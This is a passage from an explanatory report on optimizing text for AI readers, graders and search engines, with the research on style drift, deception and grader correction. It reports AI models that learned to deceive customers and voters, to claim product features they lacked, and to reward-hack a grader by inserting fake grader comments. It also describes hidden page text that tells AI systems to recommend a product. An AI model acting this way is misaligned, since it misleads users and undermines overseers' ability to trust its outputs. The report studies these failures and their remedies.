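| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages, July 2026 | 10% |
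| Pew Research Center | English-language pages published since ChatGPT's launch | 35% |
| Graphite | New English-language articles, early 2026 | 50% |

The first two figures count pages that AI wrote or edited. They come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used 490,000 pages from the same archive, and ChannelNews reported Pew's headline figures in *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*. The estimate of articles written mainly by AI comes from Graphite, a search-optimization firm, and appeared in Search Engine Journal.

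Some of these numbers are compatible. If half of new articles are machine-written, the share among all pages will be lower, because many old pages are still online. The share among all pages will also keep rising even if the share among new articles has levelled off, as Graphite found. But Pew's 10% and the 33% from Visokay and colleagues both describe English-language pages in the summer of 2026, and both teams used the detector Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector and corrected for the mistakes of both, while Pew reported the share of pages flagged. That may explain part of the gap, but a threefold difference shows how much these estimates depend on method. Pew's 35% has another weakness, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

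Machine-written text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate that it makes up 30% of .com pages but only 6% of .gov and .edu pages. The share ranged from 12% on the most heavily linked sites to 28% on the least linked, so a developer who favoured well-linked sites would collect less machine-written text.

An AI filter could instead increase the share of machine-written text. If 24% of the available pages are machine-written and the filter accepts them at twice the rate of human pages, they will make up 39% of the training set. The twofold acceptance rate is hypothetical, but some story graders do favour model-written text, so a developer who uses a grader to choose training data should check it for this bias.

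### People who write more like models

Keeping human text in the training data helps only if people continue to write differently from machines. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for signs of convergence in about 318,000 stories from Reddit, 380,000 local news articles from Patch and 80,000 computer science abstracts. They scored each text for the complexity of its writing and measured how much the scores varied from month to month.

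After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the variation declined over time in all three collections. It had already been declining among the abstracts, but the decline became steeper. Only the news articles showed a significant drop right at the release.

To see whether AI use was responsible, the researchers tested whether the monthly share of AI-written texts helped predict later changes in variation. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles, so the sudden drop in the news articles might have another cause. The result for the stories is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data.

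An experiment by Sourati and colleagues gives firmer evidence that AI editing can have this effect. They had three language models polish human texts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as a request for more clarity. The meaning stayed close to the original by an automated measure, but variation in complexity fell 21% to 50%.

Texts can vary less without getting worse individually. Miletić and Falk found that polishing can make a passage clearer, so a reader who sees only one polished passage may be better off. The loss shows up across many texts, for instance when a psychologist looks for signs of depression in how someone writes and finds that everyone's writing has become more alike.

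People may also pick up the style without using a model. In Axios's *AI is changing how we write and speak*, Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, says that even non-users "start writing more like LLMs" because they want to sound influential. The article also reports a Max Planck Institute study of 740,249 hours of recordings, which found that words ChatGPT uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common in speech. If this continues, text that people write unaided could still bring a model's style into the next training set, and no detector could reliably filter it out.

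Someone who accepts a model's edits or imitates its vocabulary usually wants to impress other people, so none of this shows that people are writing for AI readers.

### Writing for future models on purpose

A few writers do have future models in mind. In an Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander considers writing to teach models, to persuade them, and to be simulated by them, and he has doubts about all three. He thinks teaching is useful only for a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can. He thinks persuasion would work only if models were capable enough to pick out a good argument among millions of poor comments, but not capable enough to work out the answer themselves. As for simulation, he hates the imitations of his style that models already produce.

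In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, Sean Goedecke is more enthusiastic about writing for AIs, though only as a way to teach. He blogs about working in technology companies and doesn't mind whether people get his ideas from his website or from a chatbot. His example is "glue work", a term one engineer popularized for under-rewarded coordination work. He reports that GPT-5 immediately uses the term when asked about such work. He thinks this happens because models are trained on many other people's discussions of a popular post, so a writer who wants to reach models still needs human readers.

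Goedecke advises writers to write more, avoid paywalls and make pages easy for crawlers to read. He advises against changing their style, because nobody knows what style would work and the change might put people off. He also rejects the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion of being nice to AIs, arguing that models don't consciously decide what to take from their training data.

Writers who follow this advice would publish more but wouldn't cause style drift. The advice leaves out the step before training, in which developers choose the training text. Jiao and Xiong describe automated quality scorers as a normal part of that step. If a scorer gives higher scores to a certain kind of prose, style could affect whether a page gets into the training data, but an outside writer has little way of finding out which kind scores higher.

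## Checking whether the text still tells people the truth

People can prefer a text that misleads them, so asking readers which version they prefer can't show whether a rewrite harmed them. Somebody also has to compare both versions with the facts.

### Five ways to mislead a reader

Suppose the kettle shop has a model rewrite a product page to attract AI search engines. The new page could mislead customers in at least five ways, and each needs its own check:

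| Problem | Invented example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | "Boils a litre in three minutes", when the specification gives four | Compare every factual claim in both versions with the specification |
| Invented support | "92% of owners recommend it", when nobody surveyed the owners | Trace each new number, quotation and citation to a source, and read whether the source supports the claim |
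| Unearned confidence | "Prevents limescale", where the old page had "may reduce limescale" | Find each qualifier that the rewrite dropped, and ask whether the evidence justifies the firmer wording |
| Misleading emphasis | Praise for the steel body at the top, and the warning that it gets hot at the very bottom | List the facts a buyer needs, and see whether each is still there and as easy to find |
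| Text that only machines see | White letters on a white background that tell AI systems to recommend the kettle | Compare the page on the screen with the text that a crawler extracts |

The original text may already have had the same faults, so only an increase in faults can be due to optimization. A page can also pass every check and still be false if its source is false.

Programs can do some of this checking. Kong and colleagues used one to compare numbers with product specifications, and it accepted unit conversions and any number a reader could calculate from the specifications. Outside the 80 descriptions with added statistics, it flagged only 6 of the 320 that the other four methods produced, so most of the invented numbers came from adding statistics, not from GEO in general. But the program ignored claims without numbers and didn't check the customer reviews, which the methods had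 also rewritten.

Measuring how much a page has changed can't replace checking whether it is still true. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) scores faithfulness by the similarity of the old and new pages. One of its scores is the number of different words that both versions contain, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a page has 200 different words, and a rewrite makes it false by changing its only "four" to "three". That rewrite scores 199/201, or 0.99. A rewrite that keeps every word and adds an accurate safety warning with 20 new ones scores lower, at 200/220, or 0.91.

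A citation can also look more reliable than it is. *GEO-Flag* used a detector to find 898 pages that seemed to be optimized for AI search. An AI agent then rated 69% of the 6,663 citations on those pages as hard to verify, meaning that the cited source had little editorial accountability or was difficult for readers to inspect. The project assessed citations only on flagged pages, so the figure doesn't show that optimized pages cite worse sources than other pages do. The project also didn't test whether the sources supported the claims. In one study that Martinez reviewed, about 11% of 98,020 claims lacked sufficient support.

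Misleading emphasis is harder to measure, because every sentence may be true. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) uses the word "paltering" for true statements that are meant to mislead, such as a sentence about a fund's strong past returns that omits its high risks. In its study, people who labeled texts for paltering and similar faults agreed little better than chance. It may work better to ask readers of each version how risky they think the fund is, then compare their answers with the facts.

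Some hidden text is honest, such as image descriptions for blind visitors, which most people don't see. Hidden text is a problem when it contains claims or instructions missing from the visible page. Kong and colleagues rejected any upload with hidden characters, screened the rest for content meant to manipulate AI systems, and then read the remaining files themselves.

### Training models to win customers, voters and likes

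Deception can increase even when a model's instructions forbid it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each text had a source, which was an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and the instructions told the models to stay faithful to it. Training worked like this:

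1. The model writes two messages from the same source, reasoning before each.
2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays 20 audience members. Each one comments on the two messages and chooses between them.
3. The first model trains to imitate the message that the majority chose, along with the reasoning behind it. This method is called rejection fine-tuning.
4. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

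The audience members were short character sketches, among them Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. No person took part in the training.

A third model, GPT-4o, then compared messages with their sources, using 1,024 sources per task that the models hadn't trained on. For sales pitches, it looked for conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive, in wording based on US consumer law. For the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source, so the check would flag a correct figure from general knowledge and miss a false statement without numbers. El and Zou compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human labels on 20 examples for each of five checks. They matched on 18 of 20 in four of the checks and on 16 in the check for encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

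Some of the changes were small and easy to miss. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

### Large percentages of small numbers

El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. They call this a "Moloch's bargain", in which a model becomes more competitive but less aligned.

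The two halves of each pair use different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3% of the choices against the untrained model's. The increases in deception are relative to where the model started:

relative increase = (rate after − rate before) ÷ rate before

If 1 pitch in 100 is deceptive before training and 2 in 100 are afterwards, the relative increase is 100%, but only one more pitch in 100 is deceptive. A rise from 50 to 60 in 100 is a relative increase of 20%, but it adds ten deceptive pitches per 100.

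The headline pairs of figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the 14.0% from Llama with text feedback, while the two election figures come from different models. The table groups the results by run.

| Task | Model and method | Choices won against the untrained model | Flagged before | Flagged after | Relative change |
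|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

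The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise amounts to about 32 more posts, which is too many to attribute to chance. But Llama's posts contained fewer unsupported numbers after the same training, and Qwen's rate after training was still lower than Llama's before or after it.

A second simulated audience, described only by traits such as age, education and income, also chose the models' text more often. With this audience, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18.0% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change on average. Disinformation in social media rose by 9.2%, compared with 71.1% for the first audience.

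El and Zou had no comparison model trained without the audience's choices. Training a model on its own output can be enough to change its writing, as Liu's experiments with repeated self-training showed. A comparison with a model trained on randomly picked messages would have shown how much of the increase came from the audience's choices.

### What a simulated audience can show

The experiment is direct evidence about AI readers, because its audience was an AI. El and Zou point out that shoppers may increasingly leave purchases to AI assistants, and the simulated customers a seller trains on would then be similar to the real ones.

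El and Zou's study is weaker evidence about people. They asked 38 people to compare the text-feedback Llama's pitches for 49 products with the untrained model's. The participants chose the trained model's pitch 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated customers did, so the gain in appeal carried over to people. But deception probably contributed little to that gain, because GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, which would be one or two of the 49.

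The simulated customers also had to buy one of the two products, but real customers can leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations whose outcomes were known. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers went on deliberating 75% of the time and the real ones 45%. The simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy, and they are the most likely to resist a dubious claim. Real buyers can also look up a fact or return a product. El and Zou acknowledge that people might reduce the problem by penalizing fabricated information.

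### People reward misleading text too

Training on human approval might not avoid any of this. The best-known evidence is from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards designed to imitate human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' output after training than before, although it was hardly more often correct. They also approved more of the wrong output, by 24 points for the story questions and 18 for the programs.

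Later work has weakened that evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model had no access to the stories, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

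Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and didn't repeat the tests on people. They still accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment best shows how a model behaves when neither it nor its evaluator can find out the truth.

Stronger evidence now comes from political persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk with models that tried to change their minds. From more than 56,000 of these conversations, they trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. Two Llama models then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This moved opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the share of accurate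 claims fell by 2.2 points. (A model with web search rated the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.)

Persuasion went up with the number of factual claims, and the models that made the most claims tended to get more of them wrong. When told to argue with information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves didn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. Adding statistics to web pages may work on AI search engines in a similar way, since they, like people, respond to apparent evidence and usually don't check it.

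### What is specific to AI readers

It can be unclear whether a study is about human or AI readers. *Machine Bullshit* presents its results as effects of human feedback, but its models came from an earlier study, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a Llama model played both the customer and the judge. The trained assistant advised customers on products whose features only it could see. When it had no information about the feature a customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9% before training. When it knew that the product lacked the feature, it made the same claim 67.9% of the time, up from 11.8%.

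The simulated customers' satisfaction rose during training while the real usefulness of their purchases fell, because they rated the advice before finding out what they had bought. In a second version, the judge saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, and satisfaction and usefulness both rose. Judging after the outcome helps whether the judge is a person or a model. Similarly, *SafeGEO* (2026) points out that most AI search benchmarks measure a page's visibility and can't show whether the resulting recommendation harmed the user.

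Most of the problem therefore comes from optimizing for a reader who can't check the text. Such a reader rewards text that looks true, useful or well supported, so the writer learns to make it look that way. Training can also exploit other human weaknesses, such as a liking for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can pass into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

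AI readers do differ from people in a few ways. They can read text that people don't see, so a writer can tell the two audiences different things on the same page. A writer can also easily test hundreds of versions on an AI reader, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on the others. And because an AI reader doesn't use the kettle itself, it can't learn from a bad purchase as a customer would unless someone shows it the outcome.

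It is still unclear how much these differences matter. Researchers could find out by training the same model twice, once on people's choices and once on an AI audience's, and counting the unsupported claims in each version's writing, but none of these studies did that.

### Mistaken impressions of the author

A text can also give a wrong impression of its writer, even if every claim in it is true. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in Britain each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. One of three AI assistants also wrote a paragraph for each proposal, based on the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full draft. Participants could edit each AI paragraph to reflect their opinion, but they changed only 23% of them. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of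 cases.

About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted authors seemed 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, and their writing seemed 23.4 points more informative. Readers also thought these authors were better educated and richer, and more often took them for native English speakers. The changes were about half as large when the assistant reworked a full draft as when it worked from only a rating or bullet points.

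Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against how the authors came across in their own paragraphs. A well-informed person who writes awkwardly may seem poorly informed, and the assistant might correct that impression. When participants preferred the AI paragraph, about half the time they said it reflected their opinion better. To tell a correction from a distortion, a researcher would have to ask readers what they think the author believes and compare their answers with what the author reports believing.

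The impressions affected what readers did. In a game with real money, readers had 20 pence and could pass some of it to the author, who would receive three times as much and decide how much to return. They passed 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted authors. AI paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than human paragraphs did. Where the assistant had changed readers' impression of the author only a little, the extra trust was small and there was no significant extra persuasion.

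Nobody had optimized these paragraphs for an AI reader, so they aren't evidence of harmful drift. They do show that a check limited to facts would miss changes in how certain the writer sounds. A job applicant or peer reviewer who uses an assistant may come across as more certain than they are, even though the reader can't point to a false sentence.

### Labels and separate versions

One possible remedy is to tell people that AI helped write the text, though warnings to writers don't seem to do much. In a follow-up study with 669 new participants, Röttger and colleagues showed some of them a notice about the effects of AI, such as its tendency to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice made no significant difference to how often participants edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them. Choosing the AI draft predicted to change the author's apparent stance least roughly halved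 the exaggeration. But the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%, partly because these drafts also made them seem less clear and confident.

Röttger and colleagues didn't test labels for readers. In *LLM or Human?*, knowing the source changed which abstracts readers trusted most. But a label such as "edited with AI" only describes how someone made the text, and it applies equally whether AI corrected a comma or invented a survey. A link to the evidence for each important claim, or a list of the facts that changed in the rewrite, would help readers more.

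Instructions to the rewriting model also have limits, so someone has to check its output. Sourirajan and colleagues sensibly forbid their model to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. But El and Zou also instructed their models to be faithful, and some still added unsupported claims.

Another answer is to publish one version for people and another for machines. The shop could leave its kettle page as it was and give crawlers a plain list of specifications. Visitors would not see the extra headings and repeated keywords, which would resolve the concern about style for them.

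A separate machine version doesn't address the concern about honesty, and it could make matters worse. Someone who asks an AI search engine about kettles gets an answer based on the machine version, but is unlikely to open that version themselves. If it leaves out the warning about the hot steel body, they may not find out until after they buy the kettle. The same problem arises when a recruiter sees a ranking based on text that isn't in the résumé in front of them, or when a developer trains a model on pages that no visitor has read and complained about.

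Separate versions are safe only if they make the same claims. The shop can vary the layout and length, but each claim in the machine version should also appear on the page that customers see, with the same qualifications. If that page linked to the machine version, anyone could check this with the same comparison that exposes hidden text.

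## Correcting drift

A developer or publisher who finds drift can change the grader, change what the model learns from it, or check the text before it reaches people. A better grader improves every choice that depends on it, but it may have faults nobody has noticed. Checks on the finished text can catch errors from any source, but somebody has to repeat them for each new text.

### Choosing a grader by its selections

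People often choose a grader by how well its scores correlate with human scores across a large set of answers. A grader can do well on that measure and still select badly, as in this invented example:

| Answer | Value to people | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy question, answer B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard question, answer A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard question, answer B | 2 | 3 |

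The correlation is 0.95, but the grader picks the worse answer both times. Its scores reflect how easy each question is, which doesn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder form of this problem in real data. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The measure that matters for selection is

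recovery = (average value of the grader's picks − average value of random picks) ÷ (average value of the best picks − average value of random picks)

GPT-5 recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. One reason is that it used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in 67% of comparisons.

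Landesberg also tested five graders on a sample of 500 prompts:

| Grader | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks these five graders in the same order as recovery does, so it would have identified the best one here. It is less useful for deciding whether a grader is good enough, because it depends on which answers are in the test. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at close choices. A fair test uses answers that are as similar to each other as those the grader will have to choose between.

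A test for drift should also compare the grader's picks with people's picks on length, headings and other features the grader might overrate, because recovery doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes consistently favor the same kind of text.

Asking the grader to compare answers directly can help with ties. On pairs of answers, this raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But when Landesberg had graders compare all four answers to a prompt two at a time instead of scoring them separately, recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These four-answer tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, but they are reason enough to try a format on the actual task first.

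The main drawback of choosing a grader this way is that people have to judge several answers to each prompt. Landesberg avoided this by using reference scores that came with the data, but these are only a stand-in for readers' opinions. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) compares graders by having each one run knockout tournaments among eight pieces of creative writing. In a separate evaluation, the winners chosen by its new grader did 7.6 percentage points better than those chosen by a grader trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

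Running a tournament takes much less compute than training a model with each grader, but it can't show what happens once a model starts adapting to the grader. Zhang and colleagues found that training on more accurate judgements doesn't always produce better models. A developer who plans to train on a grader should therefore also do a short training run and have people judge the results.

### Scoring with length and style held equal

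If a grader overrates long answers, a developer can estimate how much length affects its choices and subtract that effect. The usual method is a regression:

log-odds that A wins = difference in quality + γ × difference in length

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing, and γ is the weight the regression gives to length. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang measure the difference in length as (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B), so 20 extra words count for more in a short answer than in a long one.

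Suppose a page has 200 words and its optimized version has 300. The difference divided by their combined length is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2. The grader picks the optimized version 65% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.62. If a regression on many other pairs has given γ = 2.5, length accounts for 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 of that. The remaining 0.12 corresponds to a win rate of 53%, so most of the optimized page's lead is associated with its extra length. The regression needs pairs whose relative length differences vary. If every rewrite were longer by the same proportion, it couldn't separate the effect of length from that of the rewrite's other changes.

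AlpacaEval, an AI-graded test of chatbots, uses a similar correction. According to *SP^2DPO* (2026), it fits a model of the grader's choices, then calculates the win rate as if both answers were equally long. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied the idea to human votes, also correcting for headings, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*.

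Correcting for length can change what an experiment seems to show. In *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), researchers suppressed patterns associated with empathy inside a Gemma model, and GPT-4o's rating of one kind of empathy in the model's replies fell by 0.40 points. But GPT-4o also gave 0.0067 points more for each extra word. With length held equal, the drop was only 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. Scores from a second program, which didn't reward length, also fell, so length explained much of the drop in GPT-4o's ratings but probably not the whole effect.

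Style control needs no new judgements, so it is one of the easiest corrections to apply. But it can remove real quality, since an answer may be longer because it is more complete. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) looked for this problem in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare chatbots without knowing which is which. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, but the adjusted ranking didn't agree better with tests of ability. For the 38 models covered by a broad index of ability, the correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for all three. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 could easily be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

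Their results also show that people respond to presentation. With the other features held equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, which would shift an even match to about 53 to 47. Removing a grader's entire preference for bold text could therefore leave it favoring bold text less than people do. If the aim is to match human readers, a developer can fit the same regression to people's choices and to the grader's, and correct only the difference. This doesn't show whether bold text helps people or just attracts their attention. Its association with votes was much weaker in conversations that had gone beyond one question, but the reason is unclear because users decide whether to continue.

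Developers can also control length during training. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), a model trained without length control wrote substantially longer answers than one trained with it. On a benchmark that corrects for length, the two scored about the same for creative writing (46.2 without length control and 48.3 with it), with overlapping margins of error. The graders were language models, so the result suggests that the extra length did little to improve the scores they gave, but it doesn't show that people preferred the shorter answers.

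### Debate training

A grader is easier to fool when it hears only from the writer. In debate training, a second player argues against each answer before the grader decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with hard maths problems:

1. A model solves a problem and writes out its solution.
2. The same model, now playing the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
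3. A weaker model, the grader, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest. If six votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the model in both roles. The grader never changes.

The baseline left out the critic. A third version replaced the grader with an answer key, to show what training could achieve with correct rewards. In the other two versions, the researchers used the key only to measure results. They tracked the solver's accuracy on problems outside the training set and how well the grader's verdicts matched the key.

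Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the grader's verdicts became less reliable. The solver learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the grader, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The grader also became more superficial, and its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the grader stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy then stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the higher peak itself because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training and wouldn't notice the baseline's accuracy falling.

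Debate training is slower, because half of the training goes to the critic and the learning rate had to be four times lower. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the grader favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble because it received more reward when the solver lost. When the researchers weakened the grader, the critic made up quotations. Letting the solver reply helped.

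A critic can also help without any training. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic made a weaker grader's verdicts on code and logic puzzles more accurate in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the grader checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. One critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions before using debate. In training, Kenton and colleagues got no such benefit from critics that didn't learn along with the solver.

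Both studies tested correctness rather than prose quality. Debate might carry over to factual claims, since a critic could point out that a number on a product page has no source and the grader could check. The grader would find it much harder to settle whether a paragraph is padded, and might side with whichever player sounds more forceful. Kenton's critics did become more emphatic and use more bold text when they had more words. For problems with a single answer, a simpler remedy is to have the grader solve the problem first, as Zhou did.

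### Training for legibility

Training on an AI reader's verdicts can also make text easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this with grade-school maths in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a model only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling whether a solution was correct.

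The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, and trained it to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded the large model in an honest role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a deceptive role for wrong solutions that did. In each new round, they trained the verifier on the latest deceptive solutions. Over the rounds, people judged the honest solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct.

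This is a counterexample to the idea that writing for machines must make text worse for people. The verifier learned from an answer key and practiced regularly against attempts to fool it. Most AI readers don't get this training. The verifier's size also mattered. One with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one of equal size led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

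The method also reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only on correctness. Kim and Lee avoided this loss by splitting the work between a solver and a "translator", which rewrites the solver's solution in a form that is easier to check and is penalized for changing the answer. Together, the two got 56.9% of test problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in the older way. Kim and Lee used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

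### Checking the finished text

**Blind human comparisons.** No matter how good the grader and training are, people should regularly compare a fresh sample of optimized texts with the originals, shown in random order and without labels. Training a grader on human-written stories, or keeping human text in a training set, may reduce drift, but neither measures what readers think of the result.

The number of judgements a comparison needs depends on the smallest difference that matters. Near an even split, the 95% margin of error is about 98 ÷ √*n* percentage points for *n* independent judgements, so 100 judgements give about ±10 points and 1,600 give about ±2.5. A good comparison also includes a fact check and has some people read several texts in a row so they can notice repeated phrases.

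**Limits on edits.** A publisher can let a model change headings, order and sentence length, but reject any draft in which a number, name, quotation or qualifier has changed. A strict limit can work, as it did for Kim and Lee's translator, which kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of test problems. A web page is harder to check, though, because it may contain dozens of claims, rather than the one final answer of a maths solution. The limit also blocks useful corrections until a person approves them, and it won't catch misleading emphasis.

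*Scoring Without the Engine* describes a formula that rates a page from 0 to 100 by features such as quotations, statistics and varied wording, without using a language model. To discourage writers from stuffing pages with these features, the formula takes the square root of each feature's value, so raising a feature from 0 to 25 out of 100 earns as many points as raising it from 25 to 100.

The formula also had to pass tests before its designers accepted it. For example, repeating keywords must not raise the score, and duplicating the whole text may add at most two points. In experiments on 500 pages, adding quotations, statistics or citations raised the score by at most about six points, and adding more of them raised it by less. The formula runs in a fraction of a second, and anyone can see how it reached a score.

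However, a page that is hard to inflate isn't necessarily good. The formula missed three kinds of spam that its designers hadn't tuned it for, including injected links and padding with stock phrases. A simple count of repeated words was better at catching heavy keyword stuffing. The score is also only a weak predictor of which page an AI search engine will cite (a rank correlation of about 0.11), and the tests used artificial edits and AI engines' citations, not readers' opinions. The formula's designers work for a company that sells GEO.

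They also tested three of the original GEO tactics on up to ten newer AI models. Adding quotations, statistics or citations didn't make any of the models cite a page significantly more than adding neutral text of the same length. If that holds on the live web, a publisher can correct this kind of drift without losing citations by leaving the additions out.

### A worked decision

Suppose a publisher has optimized its pages for an AI reader and wants to know whether to keep the new versions (the numbers here are invented). The AI reader compares 200 randomly chosen pairs of pages and picks the optimized version in 156, or 78%. People compare a separate random sample of 200 pairs and pick it in 92, or 46%, a gap of 32 percentage points.

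For two separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 200) = 0.046

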